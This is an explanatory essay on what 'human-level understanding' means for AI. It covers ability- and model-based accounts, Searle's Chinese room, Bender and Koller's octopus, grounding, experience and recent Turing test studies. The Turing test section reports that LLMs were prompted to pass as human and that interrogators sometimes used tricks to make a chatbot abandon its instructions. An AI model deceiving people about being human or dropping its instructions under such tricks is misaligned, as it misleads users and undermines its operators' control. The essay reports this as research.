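# What "human-level understanding" means for AI, and how the definition sets the distance

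## What "human-level understanding" can mean

An artificial intelligence has "human-level understanding" of something if it understands it as well as people do. Researchers, companies and critics now apply this standard mostly to large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. LLMs are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Philosophers often start from the everyday idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts fit together. They disagree about what that grasp consists of, and so do the people who study machines. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, says there's "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for something to understand.

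According to Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, AI researchers used to agree that their systems, however good at single tasks, did not understand their data the way people do. LLMs ended that agreement. One camp held that a network trained on enough text understands language, and cited the quality of its writing and its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The other camp answered that a system with no experience and no mental model of the world has learned the form of language without the meaning, and that people readily imagine a mind behind anything that talks. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

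The survey question allowed the model as much data and computing power as it needed, so different readings of the test results can hardly explain the split. The survey predates most of what LLMs can now do, but Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, still finds that disputes over AI understanding often depend less on the facts than on what each side thinks understanding requires.

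Mitchell and Krakauer leave three questions open. The first is whether it is a category mistake to speak of understanding in an LLM at all. If it is not, the second is whether LLMs form something like the concepts people think with. If they don't, the third is whether their vast stores of correlations could still serve the same function, or amount to a nonhuman form of understanding.

### The claim and its two readings

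A common claim in this debate is that current AI systems are far from understanding, if that means human understanding. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) write that LLMs are "still far from achieving understanding at the human level". They give several reasons. LLMs make things up, and engineers find it hard to remove a false belief from a model. The models perform worse on altered versions of familiar problems when those versions are rare in the training text. Trivially rewording a request can drastically change the answer. Training on text, however extensive, may also never produce a grasp of meaning.

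Later in the same paper they give up most of this as a measure of the distance, because people are also overconfident, fail to carry skills over to new tasks, and react to wording. On the revised view, the difference is that people can learn from their mistakes. Someone who mistakes a panda for a gibbon only needs to be told, while an image classifier has to be retrained. Zhang and colleagues add that we credit babies with general intelligence, even though babies understand very little, because we know they will learn.

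They were writing about the models of 2024, and results have improved a lot since. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The point about learning is less dated. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, still describes a deployed model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as fixed while people use it. Anything the model picks up from a conversation is held in the current input or in storage outside the model.

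Lin also asserts a gap, but a different one. He distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information properly in many kinds of task, from the "human-like, embodied, experiential" understanding that people have. He grants LLMs a good deal of functional understanding within bounded domains but denies them the human-like sort. Zhang and colleagues could be quoted in support of the same slogan as Lin, but they are describing how well the systems perform, while he is describing what kind of thing they are.

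A system is *human-level* if it does as well as humans at the thing measured, by whatever method, and *human-like* if it works the way humans do, whether or not its results are as good. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) call the two "logically independent" in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. A chess program that searches millions of positions plays above human level but chooses its moves very differently from a human. A simulation of a child learning subtraction that makes the child's typical mistakes might be very human-like and still be terrible at subtraction.

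Cognitive science has had a version of this distinction for about forty years. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes it from Zenon Pylyshyn, who called a model of the mind weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Centaur, a recent language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, does so very well, but the paper rates it as weakly equivalent at most.

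If "human understanding" means human-like understanding, the claim that current LLMs are far from it is nearly true by definition. They have no bodies, they learned mainly from text, and they do not keep learning as they work. If the definition requires those features, no test result can bring LLMs closer to meeting it. The claim is only nearly true by definition because "human-like" can be read strictly or loosely. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* sets aside an exact match of algorithms as neither attainable nor desirable for AI, and proposes a coarser degree of likeness, between weak and strong. Researchers would have to find out whether a given model reaches that degree.

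If "human understanding" means human-level understanding, the claim is entirely empirical. It can be true for one subject and false for another, and it can stop being true with the next model.

Writers can go wrong when they establish whether a model's understanding is human-like and then draw conclusions about whether it is human-level. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière, 2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for one form of this, dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human strategy. That criticism is fair when the difference is the only objection, but there can be a practical reason to care about process. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that psychologists trust their tests as proxies for wider abilities in people, and that this trust rests on assumptions about how people think. If a machine solves the same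 test by other means, inferring the wider ability from the test needs a new justification.

### Does S understand T?

The most careful attempt to sort out the vocabulary is *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by two cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist. It frames every claim as the question "does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target to be understood. It sorts the possible meanings of "understand" into two core accounts and two further requirements that can be added to them, and endorses none of these.

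On an **ability-based account**, understanding is the ability to answer questions, make predictions, solve problems, and say what would have happened if things had been different. For example, *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain by a set of questions. A system understands the domain if it answers them satisfactorily, with a negligible probability (below .001, say) of giving a ridiculous answer. "I don't know" is sometimes an acceptable answer.

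Zhang and colleagues also define understanding by what the subject does, but relative to a judge they call the verifier, V. V decides which lists of inputs concern an object O. The subject's understanding of O, according to V, is the set of all pairs (**I**, I_out), where **I** is one of those lists and I_out is the subject's output for that list. The definition sets no threshold for enough understanding, so V has to set one, and V may judge poorly. In their example, a person who cannot tell English from French watches an LLM handle French and concludes that it understands English.

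On a **model-based account**, a system understands something when it has the right internal properties, such as a representation of how that thing works. Many researchers now look for a *world model*, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. Defenders of this account must explain which internal properties count and how to detect them. Chen and colleagues also raise a difficult case for the account. Suppose a scan showed that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the person commonly misapplies it. Few would say that this person understands the law.

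The **history requirement** can be added to either account. It says that the ability or representation must have come about through the right connection to the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met a second Alex, who is similar enough that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the AI understands only the first Alex is relying on history, since nothing in its internal state or abilities distinguishes the two. The **experience requirement** says that the system must have the relevant subjective experience. A mother relies on it when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not yet know what love is.

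Chen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to mixing up two uses of evidence. If something *constitutes* understanding, having it is what understanding is, so finding it settles the question. If something only *indicates* understanding, it makes understanding more likely but may have another explanation. A law graduate's bar exam score is normally an indication, because examiners take it to go along with knowledge, experience and skills that the exam does not test directly. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on that exam, but it had no experience of legal work and may have lacked the wider skills as well.

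A benchmark score therefore means different things under different definitions of understanding. On a model-based account, it can only indicate understanding, not prove it. On an ability-based account, it seldom does more, because the ability covers far more cases than anyone can test. *Understanding Understanding* concedes that nobody can verify its own criterion with certainty, because the sets of questions that matter are so large, and often infinite. An operational definition says which observation settles whether something is present. It avoids this difficulty by equating understanding with the measured result, but few people who publish benchmarks want to claim so little.

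### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary machines that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances for certain times. EQUATION computes the distance from a law of physics, d = ½ × g × t², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION loses marks because its formula ignores air friction, which affected the falls recorded in the table.

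Two scientists can agree on all these facts and still disagree about which machine understands falling objects more deeply, because the answer depends on which account of understanding they use.

| Account | Deeper understanding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based, counting the score on this test | LOOK-UP | 83% against 76% |
| Ability-based, counting success on new cases | EQUATION | It gives a distance for any time; LOOK-UP has no answer outside its table |
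| Model-based | EQUATION | It represents how distance depends on time; LOOK-UP holds only separate pairs of numbers |
| Either account, with the history requirement | Depends on the origins of the table and the formula | Real measurements would tie LOOK-UP to real falls, but only to falls of that kind |
| Either account, with the experience requirement | No ready ranking | Nothing in the description concerns experience |

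The ability-based account appears twice because "what a system can do" can mean its performance on this test or in cases beyond it. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which will be somewhat inaccurate for a fall through air, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds.

The scores depend on which questions the examiners chose. Suppose LOOK-UP is right if and only if the time is in its table. Then its score of 83% means that 83% of the questions came from the table. If the examiners had drawn fewer than 76% of the questions from the table, and EQUATION's accuracy had stayed the same, EQUATION would have won even though neither machine had changed.

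The history row is less clear-cut than the others. If LOOK-UP's table records real measurements, Chen and colleagues would allow it some understanding of a narrow target, such as objects falling through air in the conditions where someone measured them, but they think it would be too generous to say it understands gravity. They don't say where EQUATION came from, though they take a correct formula as good evidence that measurements shaped it at some point. On experience, they compare the pair to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows written instructions to answer messages in Chinese, a language he cannot read. We may deny that he understands Chinese partly because being him would feel so different from being a Chinese speaker.

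### Five choices that fix a distance

Saying that a system has human-level understanding, rather than just that it understands something, requires a comparison with humans and a way to combine the results. Any statement of how far a machine is from human-level understanding therefore depends on five choices: what counts as understanding, what is to be understood, what counts as part of the system, which humans are the baseline, and how to combine separate results.

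Chen and colleagues suggest that what counts as understanding should depend on what the machine is for. If it is a tool, its performance may be all that matters, which favours an ability-based account. Someone who studies a machine to learn about chess or the human mind has more reason to care what is inside it. If the machine is a therapist or companion, history and experience plausibly matter more.

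What an AI is expected to understand can be as narrow as English syntax or as broad as "the world", and the broader it is, the further AI usually is from human-level understanding. Zhang and colleagues use apples as an example. LLMs usually answer questions about apples correctly, but most people would also expect someone who understands apples to recognize apple juice by tasting it, which no LLM can do. Many models now take in images and sound as well as text, which narrows this gap without closing it. Critics and enthusiasts can both be right about whether LLMs understand apples if only the critics count recognizing the taste as part of understanding.

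Test results can depend heavily on what counts as part of the AI system. Chen and colleagues distinguish a general type of system, a particular trained model, a trained model with access to tools, and a combination of several models, tools or people. Lin reports that GeneGPT, which connects the language model Codex to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. These models are old, but evaluators still have to decide what to count as part of the system with every new model. This is because every test uses software, called a harness, to pass the model information and carry out its actions.

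The boundary can also fall within a group that includes people. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and then the model wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin comments that the workflow changed while the model stayed the same.

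The human side of the comparison also includes the tools and time people are given. PaperQA2, a system that retrieves and reads scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on questions about the literature, compared with 73.8% for human experts. Those experts could use the internet and had up to a week for each set of questions.

The human baseline, the result a system has to match, may come from the average person, a skilled adult, an expert or the best of a group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ by culture, schooling, stage of life and access to tools. The paper concludes that the phrase makes a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

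Keller and Eisenmann's review of tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, shows how much a model's result can depend on which people it is compared with. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4 at human level on stories about false beliefs and above it on irony. Zhuang Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, found that it scored about 10 percentage points below people. Kosinski (2024) found that it solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. The tasks also differed, so the choice of comparison group cannot explain all of the variation. These results are weak evidence about current models.

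Sometimes the baseline is an idealised human whom no real person matches. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing machines with such an ideal. Zhang and colleagues come close to it when they fault LLMs for falling short of an "ideal thinker" who forms general concepts and applies them to unfamiliar problems, though they later concede that ordinary people often fail at this too.

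The method of combining results matters because machines do not have the same profile of strengths as people. Nguyen describes their abilities as jagged, superhuman in some areas and faulty in very basic ones. An average lets strengths offset weaknesses, while a rule that every part must reach the human level fails a system for a single weakness. A system that answers 98% of questions well and gives a ridiculous answer to 1% has an excellent average, but it fails the criterion in *Understanding Understanding*, which permits only a tenth as many ridiculous answers. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object to adding up results at all. They argue that a series of ever harder tests cannot establish general intelligence because the tests do not all measure the same property. Keller and Eisenmann object to the strict rule because it treats any shortfall from the human level as proof that a capacity is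 absent. They point out that such capacities come in degrees and are unevenly spread among people too.

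## Definitions that require meaning, contact with the world or experience

Some definitions of understanding require that a system's words mean something to it, connect in the right way to the things they refer to, or be accompanied by experience. People who accept these definitions often say that LLMs are far from human understanding, however well they score on tests. The best-known argument for that position is more than forty years old.

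### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he had not eaten the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle uses *strong AI* to mean the general position that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He does not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

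In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules, which identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes, to work out which symbols to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a "story," another "questions," and the symbols he hands back "answers." Eventually he answers the Chinese questions as well as a native speaker would, and as well as he answers questions in English, but he understands only the English ones.

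The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument two premises. In slightly simplified form:

1. If strong AI is true, some program C gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it.
2. A person could run C and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape, which Searle calls syntax. He also concludes, more broadly, that syntax alone never produces semantics, or meaning.

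Supporters of the **systems reply** agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but say that he is only part of a larger system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands. They reject premise 2 because, on their view, the whole system runs C, not the man. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand.

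Several philosophers doubt that memorising the rules would settle whether the system understands Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block think the result would resemble two people in one head, only one of whom knows Chinese. Cole points out that the people outside could ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers in Chinese would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. This suggests a *virtual mind reply*, which holds that premise 1 misstates what strong AI needs, because a running program might create a mind distinct from whatever runs it, much as one games console can run a character who speaks Chinese and another who speaks only English.

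These replies show that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out that something in the room understands it, but they do not show that anything does. Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question. It would if it were used as a positive argument for machine understanding, because its only evidence is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

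People who give the **robot reply** accept both premises and the conclusion but reject the wider claim that a computer running a program could never get from syntax to meaning. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, wheels and arms, so that it can learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, according to which a word refers to a thing partly because of a causal link between them. Margaret Boden, Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and Stevan Harnad have endorsed some version of the robot reply.

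Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, so for him it is the same work with more symbols. This answer is weaker than his answer to the systems reply. It again tests the man, when the claim is about the robot. This time he also can't become the whole system by memorising the rulebook, because the system includes the causal link between the camera and the hamburger in front of it, which he can't memorise.

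If Searle is right, better performance brings AI no closer to human-level understanding. He says he understands French stories less well than English ones and German stories less well still, but that a computer's understanding "is zero", the same as an adding machine's. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it, until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. We already know that LLMs run on programs, so by this reasoning no future score could be evidence that they understand.

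Searle thinks that machines can understand. He says that we are machines ourselves, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would also understand. He compares asking whether other materials could have those powers to asking whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. But he does not identify the powers, so an engineer who accepted his argument could not tell whether a new design was any closer to having them.

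### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make a narrower claim about training data, which applies to any system that has learned only to predict text. They use *form* for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or speech sounds, and *meaning* for a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i. For example, when someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window.

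Bender and Koller also define a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression (E) with its standing meaning (S), the meaning that stays constant across all its uses. Standing meanings must also connect to something outside language, for example by being true or false of the world. A body of text contains many expressions but no communicative intents (I) or standing meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text lacks the information to learn either relation, however much text it gets.

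They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O can handle small talk, because A expects only coherent, friendly messages. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and could not build the catapult. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that after messages with similar words. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To help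 her, O would have to connect the words with sticks and bears, and Bender and Koller say it would fail. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

The story supports two claims, only one of which can be tested. The first is that O has not learned meaning. Nothing O wrote could refute this, because it follows almost directly from the definition of meaning and the description of O's data. Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation shows how hard the claim is to refute. They consider a system that learns to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. They say that if it became as accurate as systems trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

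Bender and Koller's second claim is a prediction that O's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who grasps meaning, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal the difference. They argue that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. But the EQUATION machine described earlier uses arithmetic to give answers for times it has never stored.

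The prediction looks much weaker now than it did in 2020. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are generally sceptical about machine minds, but they say LLMs can produce long, novel and appropriate text across a wide range of domains. However, the prediction concerns systems that have learned from form alone, and developers now train most commercial models on more than that, so this evidence doesn't cleanly refute it.

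### Meaning from relations between words

Freire and colleagues point out that arguments of this kind depend on an *externalist* theory, in which the meaning of words depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In an *internalist* theory, meaning comes from relations among the words or concepts themselves. Distributional semantics, for example, identifies a word's meaning with its relations to other words. An LLM stores something like these relations by representing each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that places the word in a space of many dimensions. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that the vector also varies with context, so "play" has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

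In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied *conceptual role semantics* to LLMs. On this theory, a concept gets its content from the inferences it supports. Part of having the concept of a dog is being able to infer that if something is a dog, it is an animal. A model whose internal states support enough of the right inferences would have the concept, even without any contact with dogs.

Freire and colleagues object, first, that inference in LLMs does not resemble the processing that the theory describes and, second, that this processing draws on non-linguistic representations that LLMs do not start with. The first objection shows at most that LLMs are not human-like. Freire and colleagues weaken the second by citing experiments in which models trained only to predict text developed internal representations that track parts of the world.

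The writer Robert Wright uses a related idea against Searle in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. He imagines a graph that plots animals by lethality and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. An LLM builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Wright concludes that LLMs do have semantics, and that Searle's argument in its classic form is "dead".

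Searle's argument survives the objection that LLMs work with vectors. Everything an LLM does is arithmetic, which a person with enough paper and patience could do by hand without learning what a tiger is. In Wright's example, we know that the axes stand for lethality and speed only because he labelled them. Without the labels, the coordinates show only how near the points are to each other. Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

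Wright is more persuasive when he proposes a different definition. In Nonzero he suggests that to understand is to process information with structures functionally comparable to those the human brain uses to understand. This is a model-based account, and the semantic map is evidence for it. He sets experience aside because nobody can tell whether an AI has any, and he claims that Searle's 1980 paper did the same. That paper does mention consciousness, contrary to Wright's claim, but only in passing, and its argument doesn't rest on it.

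### Reference at second hand

One can also accept the externalist theory and reply that LLMs already have the connection it requires. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they belong to a community of speakers whose use of the name traces back to him. Chen and colleagues describe the corresponding view about LLMs, which Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have defended. On this view, LLMs learn from text by people who had the right connection to Napoleon, or to strawberries, so the LLMs' words can refer to the same things. Bender and Koller would then be wrong to treat text as mere form, because past use connects the words to things in the world.

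Critics answer that the right connection requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate. Bender and Koller cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Short sessions with a Mandarin speaker taught infants in English-speaking families to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but Mandarin television and radio did not. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about LLMs, which learn differently and from vastly more language.

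Even if the inherited connection is enough to make an LLM's words about something, it doesn't show how much the model understands. Someone who has just heard the name "Napoleon" for the first time can refer to him by asking who he was, while understanding almost nothing about him.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a model, as opposed to the words it produces, could be about anything. They call this the *vector grounding problem*. One possible answer, from the teleological theories that Chen and colleagues summarise, is that an internal state represents something if a selection process, such as evolution or learning, gave it the function of doing so.

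On such a theory, the answer for LLMs may depend on the stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. Schüle thinks this mostly controls the output and leaves the model's semantic capabilities unchanged, but he notes that Mollo and Millière disagree. One point in their favor is that the people judging the answers know things about the world, and Chen and colleagues count human feedback as a causal path between the world and the model. The same reasoning counts against training on text written by other models, which Chen and colleagues say can improve performance while weakening the link to real things.

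### Images, tools and robots

Searle's argument applies equally to the many models that now take in images and use software tools. A picture reaches the program as more numbers, just as the camera's signals reached the man inside the robot as more symbols.

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. If the other data are pictures, the model also needs to learn which words go with which pictures, which it can do from captions. Bender and Koller imagine a model that gets a huge amount of English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It would have no way to answer the question "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Wright's example in Nonzero is a model that correctly names an apple seen through a phone's camera and suggests desserts to make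 with it.

Similarly, Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on only Java code could not learn what the code does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short programs that specify the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn some meaning from these if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Many AI coding tools have since gone further by running the code they write and reading the result. Chen and colleagues classify using external tools as direct contact with the world.

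A robot body is another way to get such contact, and a system can have more or less of it. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that a system with both pictures and text understands strawberries more deeply than one with text alone, because strawberries have had more ways to affect it. If the thing to be understood exists only in a simulation, the system needs contact with the simulated object.

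If understanding requires grounding of this kind, developers can narrow the gap with new types of training, and have already narrowed it. But this view leaves open how much contact a system needs to reach the human level. People understand black holes and the Napoleonic Wars fairly well without having been near either. They couldn't if understanding always required direct perception, so the requirement has to vary with the subject. Requiring perception is more reasonable for the taste of apple juice than for the causes of a war.

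### Experience

Some people hold that understanding also requires consciousness. Searle came to describe his argument in these terms, writing in 2010 that it showed that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness. Harnad likewise connects understanding with conscious feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

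The requirement is most plausible for understanding another person's state of mind. Chen and colleagues give the example of grief. To understand someone who is grieving, we plausibly have to put ourselves in their place, which seems to involve feeling something of what grief is like. The requirement is less appealing for chess or falling objects, though some philosophers would extend it to anything we understand better by imagining it. For example, we can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

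Experience might also matter only as a cause of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that loving someone could be the only way to build an accurate internal model of love, but that understanding love means having the model. A machine that somehow had the model would then understand love, regardless of what it felt at the time.

Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. They have proposed indicators drawn from theories of consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system, but which indicators matter depends on which theory is right. The existing figures come from opinion surveys. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, AI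 researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and 25% that they would exist in 2034.

Someone who thinks that understanding grief requires feeling may reasonably believe, as most of those philosophers did, that current AI systems feel nothing. But this does not make the systems far from understanding grief in any sense that could guide research or a forecast, because nobody can say what would count as halfway or whether the next model will be any closer.

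## Behaviour as the standard, from the Turing test to the 2026 claim in Nature

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based only on what a machine does in conversation, so it needs no theory of meaning or experience. In February 2026 four academics used the same standard to argue in the journal Nature that LLMs already have human-level intelligence. Their claim is about intelligence, but they also treat understanding as something we infer from behaviour.

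### The imitation game

Turing started from a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator exchanges written messages with the other two and tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that his criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. Turing also predicted that, around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, and people often quote this prediction as if it were his criterion. In the version most researchers use today, a person and a machine both claim to be human.

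Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the game. According to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Turing's stated reason was that anyone who relied on the normal use of "machine" and "think" would end up surveying how people use the words, which would be absurd. Rapaport suspects a further reason. Dictionaries have defined "mechanical" partly as acting without thought, so the answer would have been no under ordinary usage before anyone had built a machine worth testing. Turing expected usage to change by the end of the twentieth century.

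Turing also compared the game to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The comparison suggests how behaviour can be evidence of understanding. An examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer, so a candidate who has only memorised answers will soon face a question that no memorised answer fits.

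It also means the result depends on the examiner. Rapaport borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who is just chatting may take an LLM for a person, while an expert looking for its weaknesses can tell that it isn't one. Rapaport would therefore rather ask whether any system consistently passes many Turing tests with many judges, and thinks it's a mistake to ask whether LLMs have passed "the" Turing test.

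### What happened when LLMs played

The largest trial used a simpler, two-player game. *Who are you?* reports that more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or an LLM and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when talking to an LLM. In this version, players can compare the machine only with their own idea of a person, and can go wrong by calling everyone human.

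Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran the harder version with three players. They reported the results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and again with a longer replication in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with one person and one AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

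Jones and Bergen instructed every LLM to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose these two models and this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

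The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

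If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, it would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 73%, so in a sense interrogators could tell it from the people, but they usually took it for the person. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 fit their idea of how a person chats better than the people did.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The persona described how to behave but gave GPT-4.5 no information about the subjects interrogators might raise. If these percentages measured understanding, a short description of an introverted person who uses slang would have doubled GPT-4.5's understanding. Bergen comments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

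Most interrogators did little to test the witnesses' understanding. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games, questions about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in 50%, and tests of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

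So an LLM can lose the game by answering too well. One that explains quantum mechanics better than most people has to hide this to pass. This makes the game a poor measure of human-level understanding, though a reasonable measure of how human-like a system's conversation is. Bergen similarly says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

More time did not help interrogators much. In the replication, 205 new participants from Prolific had 15 minutes for each game, and a typical conversation was nearly three times as long as before. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that these participants picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

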